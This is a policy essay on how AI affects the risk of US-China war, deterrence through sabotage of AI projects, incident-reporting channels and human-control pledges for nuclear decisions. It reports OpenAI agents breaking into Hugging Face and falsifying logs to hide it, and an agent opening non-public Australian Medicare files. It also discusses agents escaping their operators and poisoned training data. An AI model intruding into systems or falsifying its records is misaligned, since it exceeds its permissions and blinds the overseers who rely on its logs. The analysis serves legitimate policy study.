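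The defender can also respond. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that decoys and deception can make tracking too hard for any computer. Fearon adds that a worried country could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy antisubmarine forces. The 1991 Gulf War offers some support for Fearon's caution. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. But sensors are much better now, and governments keep their best antisubmarine methods secret, so outside experts may be relying on old information.

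An attacker might instead use a cyberattack to cut the links between leaders and their weapons. The disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. Fearon thinks states can protect themselves by isolating nuclear systems from other networks and using strong encryption with code tables printed on paper.

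Cyberattacks can reach computers that are isolated from the internet. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached such computers, apparently through removable drives. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is weaker evidence that nuclear command systems are vulnerable, since a company that serves the public online is a much easier target. Such attacks may be dangerous even before one succeeds, because a government that fears losing contact with its missiles has a reason to fire early or to let local commanders decide whether to fire.

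However, if both sides suspect that intruders are in their networks, neither can be confident that its own complicated attack would work. Fearon considers this a mild force for peace, provided the two sides are about equally exposed.

Better missile defense could also weaken retaliation by intercepting missiles that survive a first strike. Fearon doubts that AI can make such defenses nearly perfect, because an enemy can add decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or use other weapons, such as Russia's underwater drone.

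Imperfect missile defenses would matter more after a successful first strike. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and its enemy can intercept 90 percent of those launched. If the country launched them all, 20 would get through, but if a first strike had already destroyed 180, only two would. Two warheads could still destroy two cities, which might be enough to deter most leaders. But partial advances in first-strike capability and missile defense could together reduce retaliation to a level that neither could achieve alone, and a government that saw its rival working on both would have reason to worry.

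In the formula, secure nuclear weapons keep S small and c large. If retaliation raised c to 0.7, the expected value of a war that the declining state had a 70 percent chance of winning would be zero. The threshold for S would then exceed 1, and since no probability can fall by more than 1, no expected decline could justify an attack. This is a good reason to think AI is unlikely to lead the United States or China to choose a full-scale war deliberately, but a weaker reason to rule out sabotage, for which c is far lower.

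Fearon also concedes that his remedies have their own dangers. A state that loses confidence in its submarines might build more missiles, keep bombers in the air or hide weapons abroad. Any of these could restore its ability to retaliate, but could also worsen the arms race and make an accident more likely.

Leaders may misjudge all of this. Mueller points out that a government acts on what it believes about AI, so exaggerated fears can be as dangerous as real capabilities. AI companies have reason to promote high expectations, which attract investment. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential to a nervous rival. Washington would find that difficult, because companies' claims about AI get more attention than the government's.

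### Less time and mistaken blame

AI could also make war more likely during a crisis, even if it does not change the long-term balance of power. Powell shows that the temptation to strike first is another form of the commitment problem, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points, while being struck first lowers it by the same amount. Every way of dividing the stakes would then leave at least one side better off attacking.

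Faster systems leave less time to discover a mistake. By analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010, Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other before people understand what is happening. Leaders might formally remain in charge but rely on a computer's recommendation because they have no time to question it.

Mueller is less worried about accidental war because he thinks the historical evidence shows that wars do not start by accident. That evidence comes from crises in which leaders usually had at least hours to think. His conclusion may not hold for a contest between automated systems, and nobody has experience of such a contest between nuclear powers.

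Mistaken blame could be just as serious. A criminal group, a third country or an AI agent that has escaped its operators might break into an early-warning network, and the victim might think a rival was preparing a nuclear strike. Its response would depend partly on how well it had protected its weapons. In the earlier first-strike example, the government with vulnerable weapons had reason to strike first if it put the chance of attack above 30 percent, while the government with secure weapons had reason to do so only above 90 percent. An unexplained intrusion that raised the estimate from 5 to 40 percent would therefore give only the vulnerable government reason to strike. A hotline could help the two governments clear up the confusion if they had time to use it.

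### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, want to use the threat of preventive attack to deter states from trying to gain lasting dominance through AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made such an attempt, its rivals would sabotage the project.

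A state could have two reasons to sabotage a rival's rush to build superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other states. Either outcome could look worse than the risks of sabotage.

The response would escalate in stages, starting with espionage to learn what a project was doing. A rival could then interfere secretly, for example by corrupting a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers or the infrastructure they need, and finally to a wider military conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that the AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. Brundage offers some support by citing a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliable protection against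 the most capable state hackers.

Four conditions would help keep the arrangement stable. Each side needs to be able to see what its rival is building. Each should explain in advance how it would respond to particular actions. Data centers should be far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. And governments should prepare cyberattacks, so that they have an alternative to missiles.

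Debs and Monteiro's model gives MAIM some theoretical support, since in it a state does not make an investment that would visibly provoke an attack. But MAIM is meant to stop states from acquiring a capability, while mutual assured destruction discourages them from using weapons they already have. Preventing acquisition has often been harder. The United States could not prevent the Soviet Union, China or North Korea from getting the bomb, even though building one required large and distinctive facilities.

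Detection is MAIM's most obvious weakness. The political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that much of the important progress in AI happens in private code and data, which other states cannot count the way they count missiles. They can estimate the size of a data center, but Brundage doubts that they can tell from external signs alone whether its work is civilian or military.

Even good intelligence might produce many false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is truly destabilizing, and a spy agency correctly identifies 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, it would flag four or five dangerous ones and nine or ten harmless ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. Hendrycks and colleagues propose espionage and greater transparency into data centers to address this problem. Inspectors or technical guarantees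 could reduce the errors, but rivals that could agree on those could perhaps also agree on limits and would have less need for sabotage.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Building superintelligence would probably involve many gradual improvements, with no single event comparable to a nuclear test. A government could draw the line where AI systems take over AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "intelligence recursion". But developers already use AI for part of this work, so the government would have to pick an arbitrary share as the threshold. Mueller adds that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise red line, and that leaders dislike committing to a fixed response.

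A rival might not believe the warning in any case. Fearon's 1995 article recounts how Russia told Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders largely dismissed this as bluster, because Russia would have had reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing. Threats are more believable when making them requires some sacrifice, but the usual ways of showing resolve, such as mobilizing troops, can increase the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues call for clearly communicated steps and class the definition of thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution, but they do not resolve the difficulty.

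A state could also protect its project. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Dispersing the work among many sites would have a similar effect. Osirak is a discouraging precedent, since after the bombing Iraq began a larger, secret effort to build a weapon. MAIM therefore works best if states leave their most valuable AI facilities open to attack. Mueller points out that this would be difficult in the United States, where private companies own most of those facilities and many of the facilities duplicate one another. Companies also have commercial reasons to protect themselves from hackers, and that protection would gradually weaken the threat of sabotage.

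The risk of escalation seems the hardest to address. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit it by placing data centers in remote areas and starting with covert measures. But Mueller notes that a state can make its threat to retaliate more believable by putting its facilities near civilians, because an attack that kills many people is more likely to provoke a strong response. Remote data centers would therefore make sabotage less likely to escalate but harder to deter.

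The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is far behind. If China had much less to lose in AI than the United States, it might accept losing some of its own data centers in exchange for crippling the American program. The United States would then have to threaten more than equal damage, which would be more dangerous and perhaps less believable. A covert attacker might also hope to avoid being identified.

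*Against racing to AGI* treats MAIM as a different strategy from racing, because fear of sabotage could slow both sides. This is a clear advantage over a race, and MAIM also does not require goodwill. But its stability depends on accurate intelligence, restraint after an attack and each side's willingness to remain exposed to sabotage, and rivals who distrust each other are likely to lack all three.

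China might not want to attack American AI projects even if it fell behind. Mueller thinks Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy their methods and put the technology to better use. Sabotage would interfere with that plan. Mueller's view is plausible because China's policy is to spread AI through its economy, although its leaders might change their minds if they saw an American lead becoming permanent.

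### The argument for faster development

Most writers who worry about preventive war would like AI to advance more slowly. Kreps disagrees because she thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Lengthening that period, in her view, gives them more chances to make a serious mistake. She compares the period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

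She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions, a blockade or a military exercise. If rivals' systems gave similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other. Countries and companies could build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them and present their results, so no single international body would have to run them.

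The argument depends on rivals seeing signs of each other's progress, such as test results or the scale of training, but not the code itself. Kreps admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it. She also accepts that shared models could lead both sides to make the same mistake.

Her argument seems to depend mostly on openness, and speed could make the commitment problem worse. Suppose a state will eventually lose 60 percentage points in its chance of winning. If the loss comes in three steps of 20 points, each step is well below the threshold of about 44 points, and the rivals can renegotiate after each one. If the loss comes all at once, it exceeds the threshold. Powell's more general model also leads to war when power shifts too much between bargains.

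Kreps's argument is stronger if both countries advance at about the same rate. Rapid progress would then shorten the period of uncertainty while changing their relative strength very little. But neither government can be sure of keeping pace, and a fast race encourages developers to skip safety tests. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so she was partly arguing against decades of uncertainty. If Brundage's forecast is more accurate, the uncertain period may be short without any further acceleration.

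### Changing the terms of the bargain

Each term in the formula suggests a different remedy. The table changes one term at a time, starting from the example in which the threshold for S is about 0.44. A higher threshold means the declining state can tolerate a larger loss without attacking.

| Term | Change | New threshold for S | Arrangements that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, the chance of winning now | 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.56 | Better protection for weapons and data centers; limits on weapons suited to surprise attack |
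| c, the cost of war | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.56 | Secure retaliation; reliable ways to identify an attacker; penalties agreed with other states |
| 1, the most the rising state can concede at once | 1 to 1.2 | 0.67 | Early transfers of money, chips or market access; outside aid |
| d, the weight on the future | 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.50 | None worth seeking |
| S, the expected loss of strength | Smaller loss | 0.44 | Verified limits on AI development or military uses; shared access to AI |

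Some of these remedies conflict. Hardening data centers would make an attack by a rival less likely to succeed, but it might also hide more of what happens inside and so raise the rival's estimate of S. But Mueller considers better methods for tracing cyberattacks plainly desirable, because they make secret attacks riskier and help a government avoid blaming the wrong country.

Transfers of AI chips need some care because chips are also a source of power. If the rising state gives chips to the declining one, the transfer compensates the declining state now and also reduces S. If the declining state sells chips to its rising rival, S grows. Fearon studied bargains in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it. As Powell summarizes the result, states can settle peacefully through a series of small concessions, but a large jump in power can lead to war. An exchange of chips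 for restraint would therefore be safer in small deliveries than in one large one.

The weight a government puts on the future is the only term that nobody should try to change. A government that cared less about the future would be less tempted by preventive war, but it would also be more likely to break an agreement, as in the repeated racing game.

Limits on AI development address the cause most directly, provided each side can verify the other's compliance. Unverified compliance would do little good, because a declining state decides whether to attack based on the loss it expects. If S were 0.2 but the state's leaders believed it was 0.5, they would still have a reason to attack unless their rival showed them convincing evidence that they were wrong.

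## Incident channels between governments

An incident channel is a standing line of communication that governments use to warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. It could help in a crisis, when a government has to decide whether a network failure is an accident or the start of an attack. It does little to reduce the motive for a preventive attack, because it does not change which country is gaining power.

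Extending the earlier example of an unexplained intrusion shows how. The victim thought its rival 40 percent likely to be preparing a strike and, because its own weapons were vulnerable, had reason to strike first if that estimate was above 30 percent. Suppose the only other explanation is that an AI agent escaped from one of the rival's companies. The rival's government would report such an accident 80 percent of the time. If it were preparing a strike, it would falsely send the same message 40 percent of the time. On receiving the message, the victim should lower its estimate to 25 percent. If the message includes evidence that an attacker could fake only 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 8 percent.

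In the version with evidence, a victim that hears nothing should raise its estimate from 40 to 75 percent. A channel that both sides expect to work can therefore make a crisis worse if nobody uses it.

### How an alert would work

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent, and the agent gets into a Shanghai hospital's network and shuts it down. The company has to notice, so it must keep records of what its agents do on outside systems and have someone read them. But the hospital will probably notice first, so the channel should let Chinese officials ask Washington about an intrusion before any American official has heard of it.

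The company then reports to its government, preferably to a single office staffed around the clock. Officials there judge how serious the incident is by asking what has stopped working, whether the agent is still active, and whether the victim could mistake the incident for an attack by a state. The risk of such a mistake may matter more than the damage. An agent that read files in a missile warning network without breaking anything could be more dangerous than one that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

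The first message to Beijing should be short and early. It would say which systems the agent entered and when, whether the company has stopped it, and whom to call. Some of this will turn out to be wrong, but a complete report might arrive too late to calm anyone.

Chinese officials might then ask for the network addresses the agent used, so that the hospital could check them against its own records. Answering could be awkward, because the same details might expose the company's security methods or an unpatched software flaw. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

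Finally, both governments record what happened and how they responded. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that nobody can learn how the risks are changing without a collection of past cases.

### What earlier arrangements achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination to which some people have compared the new AI channel. Written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think.

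The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American aircraft took off from a carrier to help, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were in the air. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

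A working hotline doesn't guarantee honest answers. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the Washington-Moscow hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed its president.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. An uncontrolled AI agent in a warning network would fit the second description well, but China is not a party to the agreement.

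American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided, before the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop practicing attacks on each other's ships. Naval officers met regularly to review recent incidents in private, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Serious incidents reportedly fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974. But the agreement worked best when neither side wanted a collision. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that the Americans had a right to sail there.

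After the Soviet government's silence over Chernobyl, governments negotiated the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in only a few months. It requires a state to report the time and place of an accident to any country that may be affected, and then to answer that country's questions. But the duty applies only if the radiation could matter to another country's safety, and the state that had the accident makes that judgment first. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia operates a large nuclear complex. Russia denied that it was responsible, and no government has ever accepted responsibility. Other countries at least knew that something had happened, but they have no comparable sensors for AI accidents.

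Military lines between the United States and China have a worse record. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not take his calls. The two defense ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022, China suspended several sets of military talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the talks took more than a year to restore. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

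Chinese officials have sometimes argued that crisis lines make the United States feel safer about operating close to China's coast. Chinese officers may also lack permission to say anything until senior leaders have agreed on a position. Better equipment would not resolve that objection or give officers permission to speak sooner.

Contacts have recently improved. The US and Chinese militaries met to discuss crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China has usually suspended such contacts when relations were at their worst, so meetings held while relations are good are weak evidence that anyone would answer when they are bad.

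### The American–Chinese dialogue

The first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and there was no second round under President Biden.

The Trump administration restarted the talks as part of its trade negotiations. On September 24, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry evidently did not count the Geneva talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel during the trade meetings, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

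*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical texts that the two governments released after the Washington summit. Both say that the countries will exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and says the next exchange will occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls it AI and says "in November 2026". The difference in dates would matter only in a dispute over a missed deadline. The difference in names could cause more trouble. Because neither text defines "super intelligence", an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could claim that researchers' narrower meaning of the term applied.

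The two governments also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported. It is unclear how that work relates to the AI channel, and an incident involving an AI agent in a military network would seem to fall under both.

On November 10 Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue so far. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Either government would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary mentioned neither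 testing nor human judgment. These topics may therefore be American hopes more than an agreed agenda.

It is uncertain whether the November round took place. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, The Straits Times reported. Their understanding on human control of military decisions appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On November 24, a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese news magazine, still carried a note that the next dialogue was due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27, with preparations running through the trade talks. That report deserves some caution because it also said they had originally agreed to meet in the fourth quarter, which matches neither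 government's text. By early December, neither government seemed to have publicly confirmed that the meeting had happened or that the channel was operating.

The governments have left most of the channel's design unpublished. The table sets what they have announced beside what outsiders have proposed.

| Question | Announced | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" incident involving a country's models (Bessent) | Any unauthorized access by an AI agent (Triolo), or only serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan of Brookings) |
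| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing | Technical staff at AI safety institutes or new regulators (Triolo) |
| How quickly must a government report? | "Swiftly" (Bessent) | A fixed time limit (Yuyuan Tantian) |
| What must happen after an alert? | Nothing | Agreed information to share, and consequences for failing to report (Yuyuan Tantian) |

Staffing may be the hardest of these to settle. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the September dialogue according to United Daily News, are economic officials. They have the authority to reach a deal, but neither is the natural person to take an urgent call about a damaged power station. The trade negotiators would have to hand the channel to people who understand both computer networks and military alerts, and each government would have to choose an agency for the job.

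The threshold for reporting incidents involves a trade-off. If Washington had to report every website that an American agent entered without permission, Chinese officials might receive so many messages that they missed the important one. If it had to report only serious harm, it could leave out intrusions that did little damage but looked like preparations for an attack. One solution would be to send a regular written summary of minor incidents and call immediately about anything that involves military, nuclear or essential civilian systems, whatever the damage.

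### Two intrusions in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents give some idea of how such a channel would perform. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20, nine days after the attack began.

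Hugging Face is an American company, so Washington had no reason to report the attack abroad. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing would have known about a large, coordinated intrusion for several days while American officials could only say they had no explanation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

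A deadline alone would not have helped much. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy article suggested that developers report within about 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI identified its agents, the company could have waited until July 23 and still met the deadline. If they had started when the attack ended, they would have run out on July 16, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. An inquiry from the victim's government might have worked better. American officials who received one on July 13 could have asked every large developer that day to check its agents' activity, and OpenAI might have found the cause sooner.

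The falsified logs also cast doubt on an assumption in the example at the start of this section, that a government could support its explanation with evidence. If an agent can alter the records of its own behavior, its developer may send a false account in good faith, and a suspicious government will have another reason to doubt a true one. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping a second set of records that their agents cannot access.

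The other case involved much less damage but a much longer delay. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in the Australian government's Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Australia learned of the incident on September 10, 84 days later.

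Australia is one of the United States' closest allies, and the two governments exchange intelligence every day, so they already had the channels they needed. A hotline could have shortened the delay only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told an official. The remedy is better monitoring if OpenAI discovered the access only shortly before September 10, or a legal duty to report if it had known for weeks.

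The Medicare case would have required a notification under Triolo's test, because an agent entered a foreign system without permission, but probably not under Chan's, because nobody suffered serious harm. If an AI agent from the US or China opened a few files in the other country's health ministry, the intrusion could look like espionage, so Triolo's lower threshold seems safer for government systems.

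### Reporting at home

A government can report only the accidents it knows about. In the example at the start of this section, it reported 80 percent of them. Suppose that, because of weak domestic rules, it learned of only 20 percent in time to report them. In the version with evidence, a victim that received no message would then put the chance of an attack at 43 percent, about the same as its initial estimate. Four in five accidents would go unreported, leaving the vulnerable victim above its 30 percent threshold. The two cases have the same international line and differ only in domestic reporting. This supports Triolo's view that before the two governments can agree on when to notify each other, both need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents.

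The United States appears to have no general federal law of this kind. California has had a state law since January 2026. It gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare intrusion. It might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Even then, California's officials would have had to tell the federal government before it could tell anyone else. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour deadline, but it also sends reports to a state agency.

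Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first in building trust and rules. The state could improve what developers report, but it has no authority to speak for the American armed forces, and Beijing would want to hear from someone with that authority in a crisis.

Since November 2025, China has required companies that run essential infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators to report them within four hours. The rules mainly cover attacks on a company's own network, so they may not apply when a Chinese developer's AI agent breaks into someone else's network, especially abroad.

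Developers also can't report what downloaded copies of their models do on other people's computers, because they can record only what the models do on their own servers. This limit affects China more than the United States because many Chinese models are downloadable. If a copy of one attacked an American hospital, Beijing might have no information to report. American officials would need to understand this in advance, or they could wrongly conclude that Beijing was hiding something.

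Some influential Chinese experts support mandatory incident reporting. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that AI could have safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He suggested this while arguing against a general slowdown, so people who disagree about the pace of AI could still agree on reporting.

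The United States and China have also investigated an aviation accident together. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, international rules gave the United States a part in the investigation because an American company had built the aircraft. American specialists helped to recover data from its flight recorders. China led the investigation and three years later had still not published a final report. The rules brought investigators from both countries together within weeks, but they could not make either government publish what it had learned.

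## Pledges to keep nuclear and military decisions in human hands

A human-control pledge is a promise that a person, not an AI system, will decide how to respond to a possible attack, at least where nuclear weapons are involved. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have made such a pledge in some form, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Most of these pledges are one sentence long, and their value depends largely on how much that sentence covers besides the final decision.

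### From sensor to launch

A decision to retaliate would be the fourth of five steps. Satellites and radars collect signals, and software picks out possible missiles (sensing). Analysts or programs judge whether the signals mean an attack and where the missiles will land (warning). Planners offer the country's leader a few possible responses (advice). The leader chooses one (decision), and the order goes to the crews who launch the weapons (execution).

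AI could help at every stage, and some of that help would make war less likely. Software that better distinguishes missiles from reflections produces fewer false alarms, and faster processing leaves leaders more time to think. The danger comes when people later in the chain can no longer check the software's output.

Suppose a warning center reports that 40 missiles will land in 20 minutes. One program combines the satellite and radar data and estimates a 96 percent chance that the attack is real. Another compares possible responses and recommends launching the country's land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them. The duty officer sees the 96 percent estimate but not the data behind it. The president joins the call with eight minutes left. He asks whether the system is reliable, is told that it has passed every test, and approves the recommended response.

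The government has kept its promise, because a person made the decision. But everything the president knew about the attack came from the software, and he would have made the same decision if the software had been wrong.

The protection a person adds depends on having independent evidence to check the system's warnings. In a hypothetical case, a system raises a serious false alarm once in 20 years. If officers with other evidence reject nine out of ten such alarms, one gets past them about once in 200 years. If they see only the system's summary and reject one in ten, it happens about once in 22 years. A government could keep the same pledge of human control in both cases.

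In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A program that merged satellite and radar data into one probability might have been more accurate than either source alone, but it would have hidden the disagreement that helped Petrov doubt the warning.

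Passing every test is also weaker evidence of reliability here than in most fields, because nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack and developers have to train and test warning software mainly on simulations. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, adds that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that a system ignores certain threats, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. It also warns that officers under pressure may rely too heavily on a program's recommendations because they seem more objective than a colleague's.

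For the execution stage, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on an order to retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch. This would satisfy a simple human-control pledge, even though the leaders would have delegated the decision in advance and the crew would have had little information beyond what the system gave them.

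### What governments promised before Shenzhen

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge, in a joint paper for a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members. They promised to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and advice. But the three governments did not define "critical", and an officer who watches a screen might count as involved.

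Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a narrower position when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary included the same point. The meeting was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything about the combination of AI and nuclear weapons.

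The UN General Assembly then tried to set a broader standard for every nuclear-armed state. In its non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they would ensure this. Mexico and other countries proposed the resolution, according to Japan Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025).

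| Stage | What AI might do | US, British and French promise, 2022 | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Find missiles in satellite and radar data | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | Covered |
| Warning | Judge whether an attack has begun | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | Covered |
| Advice | Rank possible responses | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | Covered |
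| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Execution | Assign targets and send orders | Covered if "critical" | Unclear | Covered |

The Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. A United Nations press release lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

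RSIS reports several objections to the resolution, none of them to human control itself. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text did not reflect how AI could benefit nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification. Pakistan said the text left out other nuclear risks from AI and overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them.

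The United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" for AI. That objection fits the Trump administration's general policy. The votes of Britain and France are more revealing, because both had already promised something close to what the nuclear resolution called for. They seem willing to make such a promise but not to let other countries define it.

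### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump justified his "joint guardrails" by saying the technology "may be too super", as KJZZ reported, and didn't connect them to weapons. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", which sounds more like rules for companies than for armies.

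The account of the military part comes from Bessent, who described the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning in a CNBC interview quoted by AsiaOne. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would prevent an air-defense battery from firing automatically at an incoming missile, which existing systems can do. He also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would probably allow the battery to fire. Finally, he said no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved", which might let AI run an operation once a person had started it.

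Bessent's account goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in that it describes human involvement in decisions rather than human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which actions count as major, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out.

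*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which republishes Xinhua's account of the meeting, does not mention military decisions. A promise to stop AI systems from escaping their operators would fit Xi's call for human control as well as a promise about who orders an attack would. Under the first promise, operators could still allow an obedient AI system to choose its own targets.

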